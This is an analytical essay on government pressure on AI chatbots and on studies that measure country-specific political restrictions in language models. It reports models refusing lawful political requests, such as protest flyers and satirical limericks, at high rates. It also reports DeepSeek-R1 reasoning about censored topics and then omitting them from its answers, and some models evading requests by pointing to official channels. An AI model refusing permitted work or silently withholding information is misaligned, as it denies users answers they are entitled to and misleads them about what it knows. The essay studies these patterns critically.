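At a Senate hearing in October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, complained that Google's Gemma model had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained that language models sometimes make things up, she replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." The United States has no approval system for chatbots, and no single senator can order a product off the market.

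Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day, according to Jacob Mchangama, who runs the free-speech organization The Future of Free Speech. Google said it did this because Gemma was meant for developers and other people had been using it to ask factual questions. It kept the model available to developers, and people who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

Google may well have had that reason, and a company facing a possible defamation claim has its own motives for pulling a product. But the timing makes it hard to believe the complaint played no part. If the complaint did play a part, Google gave in to an official who had issued no formal order, and withdrew a public tool instead of correcting a few answers.

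Google used no country-specific control, such as a filter for American politics. It only needed to be able to shut off access, as the operator of any hosted service can. This is another example of the substitution effect, this time in a democracy. A developer that refuses to build country-level controls will still face this kind of pressure, and will have only blunt ways of giving in to it.

Mchangama sees the episode as part of a wider pattern of officials using rules, threats and public shaming to influence what chatbots say. He also cites the Dutch data protection authority, which warned before the October 2025 election that chatbots gave voting advice biased towards parties on the far left and far right. Blackburn's demand that a product disappear is more worrying than the Dutch authority's published criticism, which voters could weigh for themselves.

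### The missing case

None of these disputes shows a government forcing an AI developer to use an existing control for a clearly different purpose from the one it was built for. The British case comes closest, but the restrictions there remained limited to sexual content. The UAE's version of ChatGPT, as Albergotti describes it, would be a political control from the start.

That absence is weak evidence against the critics because the record is so short. Twitter's country-level tool had existed for about two years before Twitter used it to withhold content in Turkey, and someone writing in 2013 could have concluded that it was mainly a tool for blocking neo-Nazi content. The January restrictions on Grok had been in place for only nine months when Ofcom described how they had grown.

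The public record is also incomplete. Most of it comes from court orders, regulators that chose to publish, and officials who made their demands on camera. These sources would miss any demand that a government made privately and a developer quietly met. A chatbot's refusal carries no label like the one on Twitter's withheld posts, so even a researcher who collected thousands of refusals couldn't tell which ones resulted from a government request.

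Most of the public cases also involve products that caused an outcry, so they overrepresent demands made before a control existed. A request to widen an existing filter by one topic would be much less newsworthy. If Indonesia asked X to use its image safeguards against pictures mocking the president, and X agreed, that would be the example critics lack, but the public would probably learn of it only through a leak.

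## What tests of language models show

A ministry's private request to a developer may never become public, but anyone can ask a model thousands of questions and count how many it refuses. Several research groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and found political restrictions in many models, including American models asked about countries for which their developers have no known country-specific controls.

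### Ten models and ten governments

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and it published the results that July. It gave each model seven requests. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. The other two asked for an argument justifying violence against the authorities and a limerick depicting such violence.

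These requests covered ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, the requests targeted a high office such as the presidency, a named person, a ruling institution or party, and the government in general. With five repetitions, there were 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable answer. Every request was in English and came from an Australian internet address.

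The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly by country. The models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups, and over 90% of the violent requests.

Those averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for critical material from eight of the ten:

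| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

The first three rows show that a commercial model can treat the two groups alike. Google's two models presumably learned from much the same text, so later training probably explains a good part of the difference between them. The Board also suspects that the more consistent patterns come from later training and weaker ones from internet text.

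The refusals don't follow the law very closely either. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. No Taiwanese law explains this difference, though the island's dispute with Beijing may make it look like a sensitive subject. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan of Turkey but refused nearly all of those against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

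Some of the gap may also reflect concern for the user's safety. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and someone handing out such a flyer in Riyadh could go to prison. When models advised against protesting, the reasoning they produced before answering mentioned "risk" in 57% of cases for the restrictive countries and 12% for the permissive ones. That difference fits this explanation, although a model's stated reasoning is not reliable evidence of why it answered as it did. The limerick request is a cleaner test because it doesn't mention a protest, but the headline figures combine the two requests.

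The Board couldn't identify the cause. It also didn't test requests made inside the restrictive countries or in their languages, and it used developers' interfaces instead of the chat apps most people use. So Grok's perfect record from Australia doesn't show how X treats the same request from Istanbul. The individual results also rest on small samples of five flyers for each leader and model. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study and received no immediate replies.

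### Changing only the country

The effect of the country is easier to isolate when the rest of the request stays the same. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 lawful, nonviolent political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. One might ask for help organizing a petition about new election procedures in Beijing and Shanghai. A second version set the petition in Washington and Atlanta, and a third in the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven. Only the place names and the word for the government changed.

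They sent the requests in English to ten models and recorded how often each group refused outright:

| Group | China | A foreign democracy | An invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small downloadable models | 37% | 22% | 22% |

A general tendency to avoid politics can't explain the 62-point gap for the Chinese models, because it would make them less helpful in every column. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but steered the user towards official channels when the cities were Chinese.

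But the comparison does not show whether the models treat China differently because it is their developers' home or because organizing a petition there is dangerous. All the real foreign settings were democracies. Setting the same request in Vietnam or Egypt would help separate the two explanations. The American models' 23-point gap suggests that danger, or something else about China as a subject, matters to some extent. If that gap measures the part unrelated to the developer's home, about 39 points of the Chinese models' gap remain unexplained.

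The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests that involved organizing people, compared with 33% of those that only expressed or researched an opinion. This held even for requests supporting the government, where refusals rose from 24% to 54%. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier research found the same priority among Chinese social media censors, who tolerated a lot of criticism but suppressed anything that could bring people together. The models were less tolerant of criticism, refusing 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anybody. When asked to classify the requests, three of the four models could nearly always tell criticism from organizing, so the refusals didn't come from confusing the two.

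When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and the foreign countries shrank to around 20 points. This was partly because the models more often evaded requests by pointing to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Such answers made up 23% of the political responses in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counts only outright refusals would miss them, and the Oversight Board's English-only test might also have missed restrictions of this sort.

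*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) connects Chinese models' restrictions to the country's regulations. Liu and colleagues, who compared four Chinese and four American models, are more cautious and conclude that their design can't show whether regulation caused the refusals. They estimated that the difference between the two groups was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But 17 of the 70 possible ways to assign the "Chinese" label to four of the eight models gave a result at least that large, and the result disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were dropped. They also found that rewording a request often got around a refusal.

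### What DeepSeek leaves out of its answers

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but a model can also answer at length and leave out important information. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for such omissions in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each.

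DeepSeek blocked four topics with an error message and returned nothing for another eight. On 72 more, the reasoning used words from the question but the answer contained none of them. In one example, the model reasoned about the topic and then gave an obviously unrelated answer. These failures cover 84 of the 646 topics, or 13%. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage and the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, produced any of these failures.

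The 72 cases suggest that the model had relevant information and that something kept that information from reaching the user. Missing training data can't easily explain them. In subtler cases, the answer stayed on topic but left out references to government accountability or public organizing that the researchers expected based on the model's reasoning.

The true rate of suppression could be higher or lower than 13%, because an answer can repeat the word "lockdown" while omitting everything inconvenient about it, or discuss a topic properly in different words. The comparison topics were also a poor match, since none concerned China. A harmless Chinese subject, such as a new railway, would have better tested whether political sensitivity caused the difference.

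The error messages and blank replies could come from DeepSeek's servers. Qiu and colleagues list the training text, fine-tuning and a separate filter as possible causes of suppression in general. The cause matters to anyone who downloads the model, because the download doesn't include a filter that runs on DeepSeek's servers.

### How state media gets into foreign models

Researchers have direct evidence for only one source of influence, the training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces Chinese state media from a training dataset to the answers users receive.

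Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training models, for long passages that also appeared in about 730,000 articles the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that removed those sites from its data would still keep most of the copied text.

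Companies don't publish the full contents of their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and checked whether it could complete them. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained three versions of Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta. They trained one on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets with similar subjects and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original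 model and the version trained on random pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered that China is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that it is not an autocracy.

This experiment provides the strongest causal evidence among these studies because the researchers changed the text themselves and compared the results. But it used a small, old model with little Chinese in its original training, so the effect on a leading commercial model could be much weaker.

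The evidence on commercial models comes from comparing their answers in different languages. GPT-3.5's answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favorable in Chinese than in English, including its answers to questions from real users. In Tang's example, ChatGPT's English answer was that China isn't generally considered a democracy, while its Chinese answer was that this depends on the definition. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favorable to the government where the state had more control over the media.

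Those comparisons are correlations. People who write in a country's language might praise its government more for reasons unrelated to state control, and Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies settles the matter alone. They argue that influence from state media is the explanation that best fits all six. They repeated several tests on newer models for the paper's website and got similar results.

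Tang said the researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots this way. The state wrote its articles for newspaper readers, and AI companies collected them along with other text. The result resembles localization that makes a chatbot adopt a government's political line, but no one had to request it. It also works differently from the refusals in the Oversight Board's tests. The *Nature* study measured how favorable the answers were, so it doesn't explain why Claude declined to write a flyer.

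### Testing from different countries

The most direct way to test whether developers already apply unannounced country-specific controls is to ask the same question from several countries. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this by sending prompts to 15 models through VPNs in 12 countries, seven of which Freedom House rates "not free" for internet freedom. They used 1,118 questions and statements, in 13 languages, about politics, religion, sex, hate speech and generally dangerous subjects, and collected more than 700,000 answers.

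The study counted both outright refusals and "soft moderation", meaning evasive, partial or false answers. Answers were moderated most overall on the Russian connection. This is consistent with companies restricting answers to satisfy Moscow, but the study has no data on why it happened.

Some of the other differences are hard to connect to any government. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements at a 45% higher rate for a user in India than for one in Germany, and at a 74% higher rate than for one in Brazil. It's difficult to think of an Indian law that would explain this. These differences are also relative, so a 74% increase could mean a rise from 10% to about 17%, or from 1% to less than 2%.

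Soft moderation also varied by language, affecting 14.3% of answers in German and 24.9% in Zulu. Freedom House rates the internet as free in South Africa, where most Zulu speakers live, so a shortage of Zulu training text seems a more likely cause than government pressure. Lipphardt and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but don't rule out deliberate bias.

An AI system's moderation can vary widely between languages without any foreign government's involvement. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot moderated 93% of English prompts about EU elections but only 23% of Greek ones. A technical gap in the Greek version is at least as plausible an explanation as a special rule for English speakers.

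In a second paper, Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that companies' chat websites were consistently more restrictive than the interfaces they sell to software developers. Most of the studies here used the developer interfaces, so they may also understate the restrictions that ordinary users encounter.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* compared how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia answered questions about political figures in six languages. All of them withheld some information, but mostly on subjects that matter to the developer's domestic audience. At least for questions like these, domestic pressure on developers therefore seems to have a larger effect than the spread of one country's restrictions to users elsewhere.

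### How far a restriction spreads

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds. How far a restriction spreads depends on whether it is in the weights or in a filter:

| Where the restriction is | Who is affected | How to confine it to one country |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a shared model | Users of every product built on the model, including downloaded copies | Train a separate version |
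| Filter used for a whole service | Users of that service everywhere | Make the filter depend on location |
| Filter applied by location | Users who appear to be in the country | Already confined, apart from location errors |

The two DeepSeek models in the Oversight Board's tests are an example of the first row. They ran on Google's cloud, mostly in the United States, with Google's extra filters turned off. DeepSeek-V3 still favored the government in all 60 of the opinions it gave about China, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. DeepSeek-R1 did not favor governments in general, since it gave favorable opinions about Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time.

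Lipphardt and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek was no more open when they ran it on their own computers. The local copy's rate of soft moderation was 15.2% higher than the online version's, in relative terms.

A chatbot's filter can also apply to users in other countries. Lantern summarizes tests of five Chinese chatbot services, run from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025. All five blocked users' questions in the same way in all three places. The companies could have limited the filter to mainland China but hadn't.

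Someone with enough skill can try to train a restriction out of a model with downloadable weights, but nobody outside a company can edit a filter on its servers. However, Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the influence of particular training text without making the model worse. Most people who use a product built on a downloaded model also won't know there is anything to remove.

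The tests often don't show which layer of a system caused a result. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's content-review system as refusals, so their figures combine the effects of model weights and filters. The two downloadable models they tested also refused more requests about China than about other places, which suggests that filters aren't the whole explanation.

### What spillover does to the case against building controls

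These results weaken the argument that a developer can keep its model free of state influence by declining to build country-specific controls. A company that has no contact with the Chinese government may still train on text written by Chinese officials. Anthropic has no known control for Saudi Arabia, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, even though the user appeared to be in Australia.

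The critics' argument can still hold despite spillover, because it concerns the additional risk from building a control. Spillover mainly changes the baseline for the counterfactual test. If a model without any control refuses 30% of requests to criticize a king, and a new filter raises that to 90%, the filter is responsible for 60 percentage points. Critics would overstate its effect by blaming it for all 90, while defenders who say the model was censored anyway would be ignoring the 60 points it added.

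Spillover might also invite demands. A government that learns of Claude's record could reasonably ask why the model protects the Saudi crown prince but not its own president. This would be another version of the equal-treatment argument, and the developer would have to defend a distinction it may not have intended. None of these studies found a government making this argument.

The substitution effect applies here too, because a local filter could let a developer remove a restriction from the shared model. A company that wanted to obey Thai law in Thailand could train the model to criticize the king as it would anyone else, then filter those answers for Thai users. The model would then write the flyer for protesters in Brisbane. Whether Thai users would be worse off depends on how much the shared model already refused and whether the filter later expanded.

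None of the studies observed a government demand, so none measures escalation. Most tested models at only one point in time, so they can't show whether a restriction is growing. Comparing the Oversight Board's results with a later test of newer models wouldn't be enough on its own to show escalation, since companies change their models for many reasons.

To study escalation, researchers would need to ask a model the same questions regularly, from several countries, starting before a known demand. If they had been asking Grok about Erdoğan every week from Turkey and Greece before the Turkish court order against its posts in July 2025, they could have seen whether its answers changed only in Turkey, in both countries, or not at all. Questions about other Turkish politicians whom the order didn't mention could have shown whether any new restriction spread to them. The Oversight Board has published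 its questions, and Lipphardt and colleagues have released theirs, so researchers could start collecting answers before the next dispute.

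## Whether promises and design can keep a control narrow

A developer can build a narrow country-specific control and then commit to keeping it narrow, either with public promises or with a design that makes it slow and awkward to widen. This is an option between refusing every such control and accepting whatever a government asks for next.

In the cost model from earlier, a promise could replace some of the protection a company loses by building a control. Once the control existed, complying cost the company only 10, so a state that could threaten a loss of 20 could make it comply. If breaking a well-known promise added 15 to the reputational cost, complying would cost 25 and the company would refuse. A state that could threaten a loss of 80 would still make it comply. A promise therefore helps mostly against governments with moderate leverage, and only when complying would break the promise.

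### OpenAI's promises

In its February 2026 statement on localization, OpenAI made some promises for every deployment of its models and others only for products it offers directly to consumers. The promises that apply everywhere, including to OpenAI for Countries, rule out persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes". They would clearly forbid using a chatbot's filter to track dissidents. It's less clear whether a chatbot that repeats a monarchy's political line counts as manipulation, because the statement doesn't define the word.

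OpenAI's promises to consumers are more specific. Localization may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds, which would matter if a law required ChatGPT to present the official account of a massacre beside the historians' account.

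These promises depend on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company's models should behave. It says that localization should never override the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement leaves those words out of the equivalent promise, although its promise about notices assumes that the law will require some omissions. The two promises are also hard to reconcile, because a law that removes every unflattering fact about a king changes the balance of what remains, even if the notice is honest.

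OpenAI also ranks its rules. The highest, which no developer or user can override, include avoiding behavior that could violate laws. Objectivity ranks lower, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a default that explicit instructions can override. A government's demand is therefore much easier to reconcile with OpenAI's promises once parliament has written it into law. In the cost model, complying with such a demand wouldn't break the promise, so the extra 15 no longer applies.

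OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version kept the rule on objectivity, and users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new version with the old one and found the red-line principles unchanged, so the exception for legal compliance has probably survived.

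### The gap for government versions

OpenAI's consumer promises may not cover a chatbot that it builds for a government. Its promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models, and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts, to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. A ministry could therefore instruct its chatbot to present the government's side of a border dispute.

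The UAE version that Albergotti describes is for the government's own use, so it probably falls into this gap. The Estonian student pilot may too, since it is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions.

OpenAI gives two reasons for the looser rules. The first is that the consumer principles don't make sense in every case. This is reasonable, since a ministry's press office needs a tool that can write in the ministry's voice, and nobody expects a press release to be neutral. The second is that people can always use OpenAI's consumer products instead. That helps an official who has ordinary ChatGPT on a phone at home, but it helps much less if a school assigns the government's version to a 12-year-old, and not at all if the government blocks the consumer version.

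The distinction also depends on who provides the product, not on how many people use it. A government could extend its chatbot from ministries to schools and then to everybody, and the consumer promises would still not apply. A promise that took effect once a government version reached the general public would prevent this.

OpenAI can revise its own promises, but it publishes dated versions of the Model Spec, so outsiders can see if it weakens them. It is harder to tell whether its models behave as promised. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits current models don't fully reflect the updated document. The company usually writes the Model Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months later, and it has released tests of how well they follow it. If ChatGPT omits a fact about a president without notifying the user,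 the cause could be a broken promise or ordinary training error.

American regulators might eventually take an interest in such controls. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, points out that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical. A company that openly labels its omissions could at least answer a charge of secrecy, but it is uncertain whether such a policy would apply to a chatbot run for a foreign ministry.

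### Other developers

The Oversight Board notes that Google's AI Principles and Anthropic's original "constitution" for its Claude models explicitly refer to human rights. These references give critics a standard to cite, but they don't show what either company would do if a government ordered it to suppress lawful criticism. The Board found it unclear how AI companies in general handle conflicts between local law and international human rights standards.

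Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also tell their users not to violate local laws. These terms could let censorship escalate without a government request. A user in Bangkok who asks for a rude limerick about the king may be breaking the company's terms, so the company could refuse and call it a matter of policy. That refusal would not appear in any count of government demands.

### Rules proposed by outsiders

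The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, from training through release and afterwards. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, and to check their models for restrictions learned unintentionally. It says developers should share information about their safeguards with the businesses and governments that build on their models. The Board's *An Export We Don't Want* also calls for continuous assessment and oversight by independent experts.

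AI companies are free to ignore all this. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* explains that the Board issues binding recommendations only to Meta, which funds it. Meta's record does suggest notices are practical on a large scale. In 2024, Meta began telling users when it removed their content because of a government request, as the Board had recommended.

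Jacob Mchangama has proposed a public record of government requests to AI developers. It would make private pressure more embarrassing for both governments and developers, and would provide some of the evidence missing from the debate about escalation. It would need to include refused requests and define its units carefully to avoid the gaps in Twitter's published counts.

A public record could also help governments. A ministry could look up what the company had done for a neighboring state and demand the same. Publishing the legal basis for each decision would make that demand harder to justify, because the company could point to a law that the second country doesn't have.

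The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, campaign groups, investors and academics, has more detailed rules. Under its *Implementation Guidelines*, a participating company asks governments to put demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name, title and signature of the responsible official. The company should interpret both the demand and the government's jurisdiction narrowly. If it blocks something, it should tell users why and on whose authority.

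Companies can choose which excessive demands to challenge in court, based on cost, the chance of success and whether a demand is "part of a larger trend". The last criterion helps against escalation, because the tenth small addition to a blocklist may justify a lawsuit even if none of the ten would on its own.

Under the guidelines, companies also should not enter voluntary agreements that restrict users' free expression in ways that conflict with GNI's principles. This addresses a weakness in rules that cover only government orders, since a ministry can often get what it wants through a contract. A deal to make a public chatbot favor a ruling family would be hard to reconcile with this rule, though an internal drafting tool probably wouldn't raise the same problem.

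GNI's basic position is still that companies should obey applicable law while reducing the harm that bad laws do. Independent assessors review each participating company every two years, and GNI's board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort. These assessments provide an outside check, but they are infrequent. A developer that updated its blocklist weekly, as China's standard recommends, would make about 100 updates between assessments.

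### Design choices that slow escalation

The simplest safeguard is to act only on a written legal order. This rules out informal requests, such as a minister's phone call, and gives staff a good reason to refuse them. It doesn't stop a government that can easily produce orders, as Twitter found in Turkey. Officials can also bypass the legal process by reporting content as a breach of the company's own rules, so the company needs to watch for such reports. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta count those requests separately from requests based on national law.

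A developer can also tie each rule to one law in one country. A filter for Thailand's royal insult law would then have its own entry, test questions and notice. Protecting ministers too would require a second law and a second entry, so engineers couldn't quietly extend the first filter to cover them. Governments can get around this by passing more laws or interpreting an old one more broadly. Even narrow entries can add up to a very long list, so somebody needs to review their total effect.

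An expiry date forces the company to decide again whether to keep a control, which helps when the people who approved it have left and nobody remembers its original limits. Britain's trade mark blocks had an expiry date. But the date achieves nothing if renewal becomes automatic. It could even give a ministry a regular opportunity to ask for more.

Outside auditors can make secret changes much harder. For a chatbot with a separate filter, they could send the same questions with the filter on and off and compare the answers. If a filter for royal insults also changed answers about the price of rice, they would know something was wrong. They would need to test often and without telling the developer the questions in advance. But if the government openly orders a change and the company openly accepts it, auditors can report the change but not prevent it. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule for its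 photo scanner had the same limitation.

Keeping restrictions out of the model's weights protects people in other countries and makes this kind of audit possible. It doesn't remove restrictions the model learned from its training text, so auditors also have to test the model without the filter. The fine-tuning planned for the UAE would put the country's restrictions into the weights of a separate version, so nobody could switch off one restriction to see what it changes.

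None of these measures prevents a determined government from getting a wider control through an open legal process. Secrecy orders also weaken them. A government that can forbid a company to mention a demand, as Britain did with Apple's encryption notice, can keep the demand out of a public record and possibly out of the notice to users.

### The trade-off in practice

Precise controls are better for users now, but their precision also makes it easier to add new targets later. An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. In a kingdom where insulting the king is a crime, 50 of every 1,000 political questions people ask a chatbot call for an answer that would break the law. Another 150 mention the king lawfully, for example to ask about the palace budget, and 200 seek criticism of the government without mentioning him.

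The developer first adds an instruction to avoid the king altogether. The chatbot then changes the subject without explanation whenever he comes up, so users lose all 150 lawful answers. Some users will assume the chatbot doesn't know much about the monarchy.

The developer then replaces this instruction with a filter trained to detect insults. The filter wrongly blocks 10% of the lawful questions, so users lose 15 lawful answers instead of 150. The service attaches a fixed notice naming the law and the type of content withheld, because a model's own explanation is unreliable.

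A year later, an official phones and asks the developer to extend the filter to all criticism of the government. The developer asks for a written order and a legal basis, as its own rules require. It refuses the request because the insult law protects only the king. The government can drop the matter, threaten to block the chatbot or pass a new law. If parliament passes one and the developer complies, the filter gains a second rule with its own notice, and users lose another 200 answers.

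| Stage | Lawful answers about the king lost | Critical answers about the government lost | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent refusal | 150 | 0 | A change of subject |
| Narrow refusal with notice | 15 | 0 | A notice naming the insult law |
| After the wider demand | 15 | 200 | A notice naming whichever law applies |

The safeguards have replaced a phone call with a public vote in parliament, which gives opponents time to object. But they haven't protected the 200 answers, and users are now worse off than under the original silent refusal.

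Whether the narrow filter was still a good choice depends on how much it raised the chance of the wider restriction. The filter saved 135 answers, and the wider restriction loses 200. If all answers matter equally, the filter does more harm than good on average only when it raises that chance by more than 67.5 percentage points (135 divided by 200), which would be a very large effect. But criticism of the government may matter more than details of the palace budget. If each critical answer is worth five of the others, the threshold falls to 13.5 points, a much more plausible increase.

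The silent refusal isn't necessarily harder to extend, either. The developer would only have to add "and the government" to its instruction, and users who were never told about the restriction on the king would be unlikely to notice the change.
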